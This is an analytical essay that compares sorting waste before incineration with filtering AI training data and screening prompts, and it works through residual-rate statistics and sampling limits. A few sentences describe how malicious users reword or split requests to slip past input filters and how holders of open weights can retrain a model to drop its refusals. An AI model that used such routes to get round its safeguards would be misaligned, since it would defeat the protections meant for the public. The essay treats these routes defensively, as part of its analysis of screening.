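# Sorting Waste Before Burning as a Precedent for Screening AI Training Data and User Inputs

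## How waste plants and AI models take in and screen their material

Municipal solid waste is the mixed refuse of households and businesses, such as paper, plastics, food scraps, glass and broken appliances. EU countries burned about 27 per cent of theirs in 2015, according to the EU's technical reference for the industry, *Best Available Techniques (BAT) Reference Document for Waste Incineration* (Neuwahl, Cusano and colleagues, 2019). Burning shrinks the waste and yields heat and electricity. Waste managers sometimes pre-sort the waste before burning it, removing items or materials that are dangerous in a furnace, give off poisons when burned, or are worth recycling.

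AI developers screen material in a way that looks similar. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to produce text by processing an enormous amount of existing text. Some of that text could help a person build a weapon, and developers can remove it before the model learns from it. Once the model is finished, they can also check what users send it and block dangerous requests.

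Sorting waste before burning and screening AI training data and user inputs are both forms of upstream screening, which means removing a hazard from the material before the main process acts on it. A defender of such screening in AI could cite waste plants as a precedent, since they remove some of the worst items and burn the rest under controlled conditions. This argument is not an established doctrine in either field. It depends on whether upstream screening can remove hazards and leave a remainder of known size, and whether waste plants show that it can.

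### From the truck to the ash

Screening starts before waste reaches the plant. Households put glass, paper and batteries into separate containers, and dentists hand over old amalgam, which contains mercury. Whatever these schemes miss goes into the ordinary bin. Incinerators may also receive rejects from recycling plants, commercial and industrial waste, and some hazardous waste. Neuwahl and colleagues note that many plants have only limited control over what they receive, so designers have to build both the furnace and the gas cleaning to cope with a wide range of inputs.

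At the gate, staff usually weigh each load and look it over. They can spot a mattress or a large gas cylinder, but they cannot see inside a tied bag. The truck then tips the load through an opening into the bunker, a watertight concrete pit that typically holds three to five days' supply.

A crane with a grapple runs above the bunker. *Energy Recovery from the Combustion of Municipal Solid Waste (MSW)*, a public guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes this crane as sorting the waste. The European account, which is more exact, describes the operator mixing the pile so that the furnace gets fuel of fairly even size, composition and heating value. Mixing removes nothing, so if a load contains something toxic, the crane may spread it through the pile.

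The crane drops the waste into a hopper, which feeds it onto a grate, a moving metal floor that carries it through the furnace. The waste dries on the first stretch of the grate, most of it burns on the second, and the remaining combustible matter burns out on the last. The trip usually takes no more than an hour. Fans blow air up through the grate and also in above it, because much of the burning happens in the gases that rise off the waste. Operators typically keep those gases at 850 °C or more for at least two seconds, with enough oxygen to burn them completely.

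Incineration breaks down organic compounds but cannot destroy metals. Mercury and other volatile metals evaporate and leave with the exhaust, called flue gas, while most of the heavier mineral matter stays behind as ash. The flue gas also carries acid gases, dust and small amounts of toxic organic compounds, including dioxins, some of which form during or after burning.

After a boiler takes heat out of the flue gas, the plant cleans the gas with several devices, since no single one removes every pollutant. Guéguen, Trozzi and colleagues (2023), in *Municipal waste incineration*, a chapter of a European guidebook on estimating emissions, list the usual equipment: fabric filters and electrically charged plates for dust, scrubbers or injected powders for acid gases, and activated carbon for dioxins and mercury. Plants combine these units in many ways, and Neuwahl and colleagues reproduce an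 assessment that found 408 possible systems. The cleaning equipment often accounts for 15 to 35 per cent of a plant's capital cost, a rough indication of how much of the protection comes after burning.

Operators also measure stack emissions. The European standards in the Official Journal of the European Union (2019) call for continuous measurement of dust, carbon monoxide, hydrogen chloride, mercury and several other pollutants. Most other heavy metals and dioxins must be measured at least once every six months, or once a month for dioxins if the plant uses long-term sampling. A plant may measure mercury less often if its waste has a proven low and stable mercury content. The standards give the example of a single type of waste of controlled composition, which household refuse seldom is.

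Bottom ash, the coarse solid residue of burning, drops off the end of the grate, usually into a water bath that cools it. It has roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the waste's original weight but only about a tenth of its volume. Fly ash, the fine dust that the cleaning equipment catches, adds a few per cent more. Much of the mercury, cadmium and lead that the equipment removes from the gas ends up concentrated in these cleaning residues, which still need treatment or burial. Some plants sort the ash after burning to recover scrap metal.

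### Mass burn and processed fuel

The plant just described is a mass-burn plant, which burns municipal waste largely as it arrives. EPA's *Refuse Combustion* (1996) defines mass burn as involving no preparation except removing items too big for the feed system. Guéguen and colleagues add the removal of hazardous items such as compressed gas cylinders. A plant can therefore do a little pre-sorting and still count as mass-burn, and the town that supplies it may have already separated out a good deal of recyclable material. Anyone comparing "sorted" and "unsorted" burning therefore has to specify which kind of sorting they mean.

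The main alternative burns refuse-derived fuel, which is waste processed to make it more uniform. The simplest processing lines remove bulky and non-combustible items and shred the rest, while the most elaborate produce a fuel fine enough to burn alongside powdered coal. Magnets pull out iron and steel, screens separate pieces by size, and currents of air lift light material such as paper away from heavy material such as stones. Some furnaces can't work without this preparation. Fluidised beds, in which jets of air churn a layer of hot sand, need the waste to be in small pieces.

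These lines select mainly for fuel value. EPA describes the manual and mechanical separation as a way to remove materials such as glass and metals, which have little or no value as fuel. A line that removes a glass jar, which is harmless in a furnace, may let through a piece of PVC plastic, which burns well but gives off hydrogen chloride. Removing metal also removes some hazards, but a plant that processes its waste has not necessarily screened it for danger. The waste industry's experience of sorting is therefore less directly about hazard than it first appears.

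Plants that burn hazardous waste come closer to screening in the strict sense. The producer submits a signed declaration of what the waste is, where it came from and, where relevant, which toxic substances it contains. Plant staff compare the delivery with the declaration, by eye and often in a laboratory, and reject it if the two differ significantly. If the waste is poorly described, they may open every container. A factory can make such a declaration for drums of one solvent, but a street of two hundred households cannot do so for its rubbish, so municipal plants only weigh each load and look it over briefly.

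### From collected text to an answer

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than thirty countries and international organisations helped to guide, divides the making of an AI model into stages that often overlap. In the first stage, collection, automated programs gather pages from across the internet, and developers clean the results and put them into a standard format. Developers can also apply filters at this stage. A filter is any rule or program that determines whether a document stays in. These filters remove duplicates, private information, abusive material and, in some cases, documents that contain dangerous knowledge. The subject that a developer wants to keep out of the model, such as the making of biological weapons, is called the filter's target domain.

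Pretraining comes next and is the first and largest training stage. The model is a neural network, a very large set of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers called weights. To train a language model, a computer usually runs text through the network and has it predict each next fragment of a word. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. The network learns grammar, facts and ways of solving problems as this process repeats over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

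In a trained model, each page's contribution is spread across the weights and mixed with the contributions of all the other pages, so a developer cannot later remove one page the way a crane removes a gas cylinder from a waste bunker. Methods for suppressing knowledge after training, called machine unlearning, work by altering the weights again.

Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a chosen set of data. They might use medical images to produce a specialist tool, or examples and human ratings of good answers to make a general assistant more helpful. They also use this stage to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning offers another chance to screen material, and the data set is easier to check because it is far smaller than the one for pretraining. Developers often fine-tune a model again after release to keep it up to date, so modest amounts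 of new training material keep arriving while it is in use.

Before release, the developer usually builds the model into a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines one or more models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. A user's request, or prompt, enters this system along with anything else the model needs to answer it. That may include documents the system has just fetched from the web or a company's own files, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. These documents become part of the model's input but don't change its weights.

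This gives the developer several more places to screen. One filter can check the prompt, and another the fetched documents, which the training-data filters may never have screened. An output filter can check the answer before the user receives it. This roughly corresponds to flue-gas cleaning, which also treats what the process has already produced. Bengio and colleagues, reasoning that each layer may fail, describe systems that combine several such layers with a model trained to behave safely.

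### What a classifier does

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. It will throw out a chemistry lesson that mentions nerve gas but pass a recipe for nerve gas that uses none of the listed words, so developers also use classifiers.

A classifier, such as an email spam filter, is a program that assigns items to categories, often by scoring them first. To make a classifier for dangerous text, a developer gathers examples, has people or another model label them as dangerous or harmless, and trains a program to reproduce those labels. The program then scores unlabelled documents, and the developer blocks everything that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous material but also more harmless material.

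A classifier sorts material by its resemblance to labelled examples, so it repeats any confusion in the labels. Waste is often easy to label, since a pressurised gas cylinder is a hazard in any furnace. Text is harder because much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A paper on how a virus enters cells can be equally useful to a vaccine designer and an attacker, and a classifier can't tell from the text which of them will read it.

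### Screening the data and screening the inputs

Developers may use much the same kind of classifier to filter training data and users' requests, but for different purposes. They screen the pretraining data once for each model, before the model exists, with the aim of preventing it from ever acquiring dangerous knowledge. They screen inputs for as long as the model is in use, to try to keep people from drawing on dangerous knowledge that remains in the model.

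Errors by the data filter and the input filter also have different consequences. If the data filter misses a document, the model trains on it, and whatever it learns stays until someone retrains or alters the model. If the input filter misses a request, the error affects one answer to one user. That answer may do lasting harm, but the developer can improve the filter the next day without changing the model.

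Most people who wrote the web pages in a training set weren't trying to get past a filter, but a malicious user is. That user can see when the system refuses and try again by rewording the request or breaking the task into steps that look innocent. The input filter also has little time for each decision because someone is waiting for a reply.

The timing of the check at a waste plant's gate resembles that of screening user inputs to an AI model. The furnace is already built when each load arrives, and a missed item passes through within hours or days. Refuse may corrode the boiler a little, but it does not determine what the furnace can do later. Waste plants therefore have no close counterpart to pretraining text, which determines what a model can do.

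The distinction matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. When a company runs a model on its own computers, every request passes through any filters the company has installed. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters or retrain it to drop its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The effects of screening the training data remain in the downloaded weights. Such screening is therefore one of the few safeguards that a user cannot simply switch off, although a determined user can still train the model further on new material. Most open-weight releases do not include the training data, so an outsider can have the complete model and still be unable to check what the developer's filter let through.

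## What sorting waste before burning removes

Much of the municipal waste that Europe burns goes into the furnace without mechanical sorting. Denmark burns about 54 per cent of its municipal waste this way, the Netherlands 42 per cent and Germany 30 per cent. Austria burned 54 per cent unsorted in 2020, and a further 32 per cent after some mechanical treatment. All four countries collect food waste separately, which keeps some of it out of the ordinary bin. After collection, the unsorted share gets little more than a quick look at the gate.

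A precedent for screening therefore has to come from the plants that do sort.

### Sorting for scrap and carbon

While the lines that make refuse-derived fuel select for what burns well, newer lines for mixed household waste remove materials that can be sold, and plastics, whose carbon comes mostly from oil and gas and adds to global warming when burned. The consultant Dominic Hogg modelled such a line for Zero Waste Europe, a network that campaigns against incineration. According to Resource Media's *Leftover Mixed Waste Sorting can make valuable savings prior to incineration*, the line would remove about 215 kg from each tonne of waste, leaving 785 kg to be burned. It targets all the metals, a high proportion of the plastics, and some paper, card and textiles. In the central scenario, selling these materials brings in about €37 per tonne of waste. Hogg bases his case for the line on this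 income and on the carbon dioxide emissions that sorting avoids.

Working plants have similar aims. IVAR, a municipal company in Norway, sorts 40 tonnes of mixed waste an hour into five kinds of plastic, several kinds of paper and card, and metals, according to Zero Waste Europe's *Sorting residual waste is necessary to mitigate climate change*. The five plastics do not include PVC, which is a source of hydrogen chloride. The weight of material such a line recovers therefore does not measure how much danger it has removed. Measuring that requires burning sorted and unsorted waste in the same plant and comparing what comes out.

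### Sorted and raw waste in an Ontario plant

In 1991 Ontario regulators were drafting a permit for a 400-tonne-a-day plant in Brampton with sorting machinery in front of its furnaces. They wanted measurements of the worst case but did not know whether sorted or unsorted waste would produce it, so they required tests with both. Chandler and Rigo (1996) analysed the results in *Waste Separation*.

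The machinery was mainly two large rotating drums. Each tore open the bags, tumbled the waste past magnets that caught iron and steel, and sifted out glass, grit, grass clippings and other fine material. Aluminium was removed afterwards. The gas cleaning used a water spray, powdered lime and a fabric filter, and was good for its time.

Between May 1992 and November 1995 test crews sampled the stack for four hours at a time, looking for up to 30 metals as well as dioxins and other organic compounds. For most pollutants Chandler and Rigo had 27 runs. The runs differed in season and in how hard the crews were working the filter, as well as in the feed, so a simple comparison of averages would have mixed these influences together. Chandler and Rigo separated them with a regression, which for each pollutant had roughly this form:

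ln C = a + b·(winter) + c·(autumn) + d·(heavy filter load) + s·(sorted waste) + error

C is the concentration in the stack gas. Each term in brackets equals 1 if the description fits the run and 0 otherwise. The coefficient s is the effect of sorting after allowing for season and filter load. A value of −0.5, for example, would mean sorted waste gave about 61 per cent of the emissions of raw waste.

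When so many pollutants are tested, a few will seem to respond to sorting just by chance. Chandler and Rigo therefore counted an effect as significant at the 95 per cent level only if it was at least 3.8 times its standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty. For a single pollutant, the threshold would normally be about two standard errors.

No effect of sorting met that standard. Cadmium fell with sorted waste and copper rose, but these changes were significant only at the looser 90 and 80 per cent levels. Both effects appeared only once the data included tests from 1994, and disappeared when Chandler and Rigo dropped readings no higher than those from an unused sampler. Dioxins showed no significant change. Chandler and Rigo concluded that sorting made no meaningful difference to stack emissions and attributed the few apparent effects to noise.

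The filter seems to have mattered more than the sorting. Its bags were almost new when testing began, and a fabric filter works better once dust has built up on the cloth. Cadmium in the stack gas fell from about 720 micrograms per cubic metre in the first run to less than 1 in the ninth. A change that large could hide almost any effect of sorting or be mistaken for one.

The winter runs complicate the case for removing a hazard by removing the objects that contain it. Cadmium and mercury were both lower in winter, when the waste contained no grass. Chandler and Rigo link this to an earlier Canadian waste analysis, which found more than half of some trace metals in garden waste, wood, paper and fine debris. A sorter looking for batteries and scrap would miss most of that metal because it is spread thinly through material that looks harmless. A text filter would have the same problem if dangerous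 knowledge were scattered in fragments across ordinary documents.

### The same machinery in Tennessee

The drums at Brampton used a system from National Recovery Technologies, a Nashville company that had already reported much better results from a 200-ton-a-day plant in Gallatin, Tennessee. In *Mass Fired Energy Conversion Efficiency, Emissions, and Capacity*, Sommer, Kenny and colleagues (1986) compared the flue gas from raw waste with the gas from waste that had lost most of its metal, glass and other non-combustible material. Cadmium was 73 per cent lower with sorted waste, chromium 63 per cent, lead 52 per cent and arsenic 34 per cent. Sulphur dioxide hardly changed, and hydrogen chloride rose by 17 per cent. Chandler and Rigo's own account of the system offers a likely reason for the increase, which is that sorting removes material low in chlorine and material richer in chlorine takes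 its place.

The crews at Gallatin measured the gas before it reached the cleaning equipment, so these reductions are in what the furnace produced, not in what people nearby breathed. They also ran few tests. The figures for raw waste came from one week in February 1983. The figures for sorted waste are the average of two tests, one on a single day that week and one in October 1984, by which time the waste may have changed.

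Sommer and colleagues later extended the work to three plants in *Mass burn incineration with a presorted MSW fuel* (1989). They again reported significantly less heavy metal in the flue gas and ash, and found that discarded car batteries supplied much of the lead. Sorting handles this kind of hazard well because a car battery is large and holds kilograms of lead in one place.

*Municipal Solid Waste Materials Recovery Study*, by John Holck of the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency, reviewed this research for state legislators. Holck explains that the system removed an estimated 90 per cent of the steel, glass and grit and 75 per cent of the aluminium, along with batteries and some PVC and other rigid plastics. Because it removed all of these together, no one could tell which removal had helped. After sorting, water could wash less lead but more cadmium out of the bottom ash. Holck notes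 that the metals most easily washed out are concentrated in the fly ash, which the company had not tested.

Holck also describes a $1.2 million study in California in which two crews sampled emissions at the same time. Volatile metals in the waste correlated well with those in the ash and the air, but the emission results seemed to vary more with the crew and the laboratory than with the kind of waste. Minnesota had planned a similar project but dropped the field work after seeing how hard it would be.

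### Dioxins in a Chinese plant

Much of the dioxin in flue gas forms inside the plant, so sorting can reduce it only indirectly, by changing what burns and how well it burns.

*Effect of MSW source-classified collection on the emission of PCDDs/Fs* (2008), an article in the *Journal of Hazardous Materials*, compared ordinary mixed waste with sorted waste in a full-scale Chinese incinerator. The sorted waste came from a new scheme that collected different kinds of waste separately, and was then treated to remove water. It contained less chlorine, heavy metal and moisture than the mixed waste, and gave more heat.

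The researchers reported dioxins in nanograms of I-TEQ, a unit that weights each compound by its toxicity. Before cleaning, the gas from the sorted waste contained 9.28 nanograms per cubic metre. This was 69.4 per cent of the level from mixed waste, so the mixed-waste level was about 13.4. After cleaning, the gas from the sorted waste contained 0.12 nanograms per cubic metre.

Sorting and draining together cut the dioxins in the raw gas by about 31 per cent, from 13.4 to 9.28 nanograms per cubic metre. The cleaning equipment then removed about 99 per cent of the rest. If it had removed the same percentage from the gas produced by mixed waste, the stack would have released about 0.17 nanograms per cubic metre. On that assumption, sorting and draining lowered the final emission by about 0.05 nanograms per cubic metre, while the cleaning equipment removed more than 9.

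The comparison slightly understates the benefit of sorting, because the operators had also started using 20 per cent less activated carbon. Part of the benefit of cleaner waste was therefore the money saved on carbon. Sorting also leaves less dioxin for the filter to catch and transfer to the fly ash.

### Why the results differ

The simplest difference is where the crews sampled the gas. In Tennessee they sampled it before cleaning, in China before and after, and in Ontario only at the stack. Chandler and Rigo wanted to sample it before the filter, but the plant's layout made that impossible.

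Suppose that raw waste puts 100 units of cadmium into the gas and sorted waste puts in 27, as at Gallatin. A filter that catches 99 per cent releases 1 unit from the raw waste and 0.27 from the sorted waste. Sorting still cuts emissions by 73 per cent, but that is now a cut of only 0.73 units. If the filter's catch rate falls to 96 per cent, sorted waste releases 1.08 units, slightly more than raw waste did at 99 per cent. Filter performance varied enough in Ontario that sorting could have made a real difference in the furnace without clearly changing emissions at the stack.

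The Ontario study also had limited power to detect a moderate effect. A cut of 31 per cent, the size of the Chinese one, corresponds to an s of about −0.37 in the regression. For an effect of that size to reach the threshold of 3.8 standard errors, the standard error had to be below 0.1, equivalent to an uncertainty of about 10 per cent in the ratio of sorted to raw emissions. Twenty-seven runs spread over different seasons, filter loads and ages of cloth were unlikely to achieve that precision. The result is therefore good evidence that sorting was not the main control on emissions at Brampton, but weak evidence that it had no effect.

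The sorters also removed different things. The Ontario drums took out metal, glass and grass and sent the rest to furnaces that kept their second chamber above 1,000 °C with both sorted and unsorted waste. The Chinese scheme also removed water. Wet waste burns poorly, and poor burning produces more dioxin, so much of the headline reduction that seems to come from sorting may have come from draining. The published comparison does not separate the effects of sorting and draining.

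The Gallatin study had four authors, three from the company that sold the sorting system and one from Vanderbilt University. They calculated that a buyer of the equipment would earn 66 per cent a year on the investment. The US Department of Energy paid for the research. Chandler and Rigo each ran a consultancy, and the Region of Peel funded their Ontario tests. They had recently co-written a report for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that found little connection between chlorine in waste and dioxin from the stack, and their paper opens by criticising proposals to ban materials from incinerators. None of this shows that either group got its numbers wrong, but the seller of the machines found a large benefit and the critics of such measures found none. The design of each study, which measured gas before cleaning in one and after cleaning in the other, also happened to favour its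 authors' view.

Evidence from older plants suggests that sorting matters most when waste contains more plastic than the gas-cleaning equipment can handle. Yasuda, Ootsuka and Kaneko (1981), in *The Emissions of Heavy Metals for Municipal Solid Waste Incineration*, found that emissions of cadmium, lead, zinc and tin from Japanese incinerators rose with the quantity of plastics in the waste, especially plastics containing chlorine. This correlation does not show whether the plastics brought the metals in or helped metals from other sources escape. The plants cleaned their gas with electrostatic precipitators, which use electrically charged plates to catch dust. The precipitators coped well when plastics made up 7 to 13 per cent of the waste, but they lacked the capacity for much more.

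If a plant's gas-cleaning equipment is near its limit, removing some of the plastic could bring the load back within what the equipment can handle, and stack emissions would fall by a larger proportion than the share of plastic removed. Emissions would change little at a plant with plenty of spare cleaning capacity. Most modern plants are like this, which is one reason they can burn so much waste unsorted.

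### Mercury, where every gram removed helps

The hazards discussed so far do harm roughly in proportion to their amount. Halving the cadmium in the air, for example, roughly halves its harm. An imperfect sorter is still useful against such a hazard, because nobody breathes the grams it catches and the grams it misses are no more harmful than before.

Mercury is the best example, since the equipment typical of plants in the early 1990s was poor at catching it. Yasuda and colleagues attributed the mercury in plant emissions to thermometers, fluorescent lamps and a type of dry-cell battery. To keep the batteries' mercury out of the furnace, households could hand in old batteries separately, or manufacturers could stop putting mercury in them, so that no one would have to find a small battery in a tied bag.

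Hansard (1986), the record of the UK Parliament, describes a programme by Europe's battery makers to cut the mercury in waste from household batteries by 70 per cent by 1990. The effect on chimney emissions would depend on how much of the mercury came from batteries. If batteries supplied 80 per cent of it, a 70 per cent cut would lower the total by 56 per cent, and if they supplied half, the total would fall by 35 per cent. Opinions on that share differed, and the Canadian analysis that Chandler and Rigo cite found a large percentage of the mercury in garden waste, which changing batteries would not reduce.

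The Solid Waste Association of North America's *Mercury Emissions From Municipal Solid Waste Combustors* (1993), published by a government laboratory, projected that mercury emissions from US waste burners would fall from about 97 tonnes in 1989 to 4 tonnes in 2000. According to Darcey's *NREL Identifies Means Of Reducing Mercury Emissions* (1993), the forecast assumed both that batteries and fluorescent lamps would no longer be in the waste and that plants would install wet scrubbers and carbon treatment. The forecasters doubted that the industry would adopt this equipment.

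The 70 per cent was a target and the fall to 4 tonnes a projection, so neither measures how removing mercury from batteries affected emissions. The forecast also combines cleaner products with better gas cleaning, so the projected fall can't be credited to either one alone. The simpler argument for removing mercury at source is that filters don't have to catch what manufacturers leave out of their products.

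### Gas canisters, where one miss is enough

A pressurised canister does no harm until it bursts, but then it can damage the furnace by itself. Mixing it with tonnes of harmless waste does not weaken the explosion.

The most common hazard is nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, which people inhale as a drug and which is sold in metal cylinders for whipping cream. Cylinders that seem empty may still hold gas under pressure. Staff at Cory's Riverside plant in London identified about 670,000 cylinders in a year's waste, and about 4,000 of them exploded, according to the Environmental Services Association's *Laughing gas cylinder explosions surge despite change in law* (2026). That is about 0.6 per cent of the cylinders, or eleven explosions a day on average. The association, which represents British waste companies, estimates that the damage exceeds £1.5 million a year at some individual plants.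 Its members have bought detection systems that use AI, but Charlotte Rule, its head of climate and energy policy, says that the cylinders are hard to find and that some inevitably get through.

Dutch plants have tried harder to sort out laughing gas cylinders. NL Times' *Explosion of laughing gas cylinders costs waste industry millions* (2024) reports that workers often separate cylinders by hand, and that plants also use metal shredders and magnets before burning. Nearly 10,000 of the roughly 400,000 cylinders thrown away in the Netherlands in 2024 still exploded, causing more than €50 million in damage, or about €5,000 per explosion. One explosion at an Austrian plant cost far more, about €400,000 in damage and lost operation, according to *Waste Management and Trade Union Associations fully support the proposed REACH restrictions* (2025) by FEAD, the European association of private waste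 companies. FEAD also counted more than 2,000 explosions in Belgium in the first seven months of 2024. At least one Belgian plant had a furnace line out of action for repairs on 62 of those 210 days.

All these figures come from an industry that wants governments to ban retail sales of large cylinders, so it has reason to stress the cost. Circular Online's *Nitrous oxide canisters caused £4.7m in damage to Veolia EfW facilities* reports that, by Veolia's account, canisters put its British plants out of action for more than 745 hours in 2025.

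Better sorting would still reduce the number of explosions. Suppose a country throws away 400,000 cylinders a year, sorters catch 99 per cent of them, and one in ten of those they miss explodes. The sorters would miss 4,000 cylinders, causing 400 explosions a year, compared with 40,000 without sorting on the same assumption. That reduction would please an operator concerned with yearly repair bills, but it would not be enough for someone who needs to avoid even one explosion. Avoiding every explosion is usually too strict a standard for cylinders, since most explosions leave a plant that can be repaired. It is the right standard where a single miss could cause a disaster, which may be true of some of the knowledge that AI developers try to filter out.

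Sorting can also cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. In October 2025, a cylinder going through a shredder before burning at a Dutch plant run by Attero flew across the bunker hall and out through the roof. EUWID's *Attero* (2025) reports that no employee was hurt.

Rules made elsewhere also change which canisters arrive, so a sorter set up for last year's canisters may be looking for the wrong kind. Dutch users could once return a cylinder for a deposit of up to €30. When the government banned laughing gas in January 2023, the deposits ended and cylinders began turning up in bins and parks. In Britain, the Environmental Services Association (ESA) believes that a law against possession pushed users from small cartridges to much larger cylinders, which are more dangerous in a furnace. *ESA calls for expanded ban on nitrous oxide cylinders* reported that by November 2026 the association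 was asking for a ban on retail sales of medium-sized cylinders too.

### Batteries that burn before they reach the furnace

Lithium batteries have become a similar problem, but they often catch fire earlier, when a truck or machine crushes them. In July 2026, about 40 firefighters attended a fire at a waste transfer station in Southwark, London. According to London Fire Brigade's *Fire at waste transfer facility* (2026), one failed battery in the pile probably started it.

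FEAD estimates that about 10,900 battery fires broke out in the EU's waste sector in 2025 and did €2.66 billion of damage, or roughly €244,000 a fire, according to Hub-4's *Battery fires cost the European waste sector more than €2.6 billion* (2026). These estimates come from an association whose members bear most of the cost, though FEAD believes the true number of fires is higher. The same companies spent about €730 million on fire prevention that year. But Austria told other EU governments that several fires in the summer of 2025 had each caused millions of euros of damage despite state-of-the-art precautions, according to RECYCLING magazine's *Rising lithium battery fires in waste management* (2025).

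Sorting at the incinerator comes too late for many of these batteries. A battery reaches a sorting line after going through a bin and a compacting truck, and the line itself may break it open. The London Fire Brigade directs its advice at the person holding the battery, who knows what it is and can still keep it out of the bin.

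## How a residual rate is defined and measured

Waste plant operators discover many of the hazardous items they missed when gas cylinders explode or batteries catch fire. A dangerous document that gets past a text filter gives no such signal, so the developer has to estimate how many of these documents remain.

### From recall to residual risk

A filter sorts material into four groups: hazardous items it catches (C), hazardous items it misses (M), harmless items it removes by mistake (F) and harmless items it lets through (G). The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

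recall = C / (C + M)

precision = C / (C + F)

false positive rate = F / (F + G)

residual rate = M / (M + G)

Recall is the share of hazardous items that the filter catches, and precision is the share of caught items that are hazardous. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter removes. The residual rate is the share of items that pass the filter that are hazardous.

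Suppose a developer has 500 billion tokens of text, a token being a word or a piece of one, and 0.1 per cent of them are hazardous. A filter with 99 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 1 per cent would divide them as follows:

| | Removed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tokens | 495 million | 5 million |
| Harmless tokens | 5 billion | 494.5 billion |

The 5 million missed tokens make up about 1 in 100,000 of the remaining text. Precision is only 9 per cent, because there is so much harmless text that 1 per cent of it is ten times as large as all the hazardous text.

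The size of the example is realistic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filters for dangerous biology on about 500 billion tokens of English web text, made up of 410 million documents averaging roughly 1,200 tokens each. At that length, 5 million tokens would fill about 4,100 documents.

Recall alone does not settle the residual rate, which also depends on how much hazard the material held to begin with. If p is the hazardous share before screening, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

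residual rate = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

For a rare hazard and a low false positive rate, this is close to p(1 − r).

The starting share can make a large difference to the residual rate. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text, a stand-in for a dangerous subject, out of a collection of educational web pages. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, their classifier would have missed 15 per cent of the medical documents. They chose a lower threshold, which caught 99 per cent but removed a fifth of all tokens, and more than half of the removed documents were not medical. If the removed documents were of average length, about 9 per cent of the collection was medical at the start, and roughly 1 in 900 of the remaining documents still was. At the same recall, this residual rate is over a hundred times the one in the example above, because medicine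 is such a common subject.

Residual risk is the expected harm from what remains, so it also depends on what a missed item can do. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) applies similar reasoning to harmful posts, multiplying the number of views by the impact of each view. For a hazard that adds up gram by gram, as mercury does, the formula is

residual risk = M × average harm per missed item

Where one item can cause a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is more informative. If each of M missed items has an independent chance a of causing disaster, that chance is 1 − (1 − a)^M. With 4,100 missed documents and a at one in a million, it is about 0.4 per cent, and a better filter that missed only 410 would cut it to 0.04 per cent. With a at one in a hundred, the same improvement would barely help, because disaster is practically certain with 4,100 missed documents and still 98 per cent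 likely with 410.

The value of a may also differ between models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. If they do, a residual rate that is acceptable for one model may be too high for a larger one.

### What a clean sample can exclude

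Precision is the easiest of these quantities to measure because reviewers only need to check what the filter caught. Meta's *Precision* describes how the company estimates it from samples of the posts it acted against. Measuring recall or the residual rate requires searching through everything the filter passed.

Social media companies ran into this difficulty early. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found over 97 per cent before any user complained about it, but noted that this figure does not show what the company missed. It therefore prefers prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. YouTube publishes a similar figure. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that YouTube estimates it by taking a sample of views and sending the videos to reviewers.

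An AI developer can also draw a random sample of n documents from the text that passed. If the residual rate is q, the chance that the sample contains no hazard is (1 − q)^n. Setting this chance at 5 per cent and solving for q gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 300 clean documents, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the residual rate is below 1 per cent. Excluding a rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 clean documents. At a minute each, reading them would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

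A filter with a residual rate of 1 in 100,000 documents would almost always fail a test that requires finding no hazards in 300,000 documents, since a sample of that size would contain three on average. A filter with a tenth of that rate would pass about three times in four. Estimating the rate requires reading more documents than showing that it is below a limit. To get within about 20 per cent of the true figure, the developer needs to find around 100 hazards, which at a rate of 1 in 100,000 means reading 10 million documents.

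Lawyers who use software to find relevant documents for a lawsuit face the same problem on a smaller scale. They call the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the profession's "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. Finding no relevant documents in a sample of that size excludes only rates above about 1 in 800. If the hazard in the 500-billion-token example came in whole documents, the unfiltered corpus would have a 9 per cent chance of passing that test.

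Some legal teams also test a sample, retrain the software if the sample contains relevant documents, and test again. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns that repeated testing makes the process more likely to stop because a sample missed the remaining relevant documents by chance. If retraining changed nothing and each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass would exceed 50 per cent after 14 tests.

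Purely random sampling is wasteful when hazards are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes using a model to guide sampling at Pinterest, where violations are rare and human labels are expensive. Such schemes usually sample more of the items that the model scores as suspicious, then give those items less weight in the final estimate. This saves labour if the scores are informative. However, reviewers seldom see hazards that the model scores as harmless, because few of those items are sampled.

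### Who checks the sample

The rule of three assumes that the checker recognises every hazard in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked when a study reports no harm. If the checker recognises only a share s of the hazards, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3/(ns).

Developers often use a language model as the checker because it is cheap. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that such a judge, used on AI agents that carry out transactions, recognised only about 20 per cent of the known kinds of fault. If s is 20 per cent, a sample of 300,000 documents in which the checker finds no hazards rules out only rates above 1 in 20,000, and the developer would need 1.5 million such documents to rule out rates above 1 in 100,000. A report of no hazards means very little if nobody has measured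 s.

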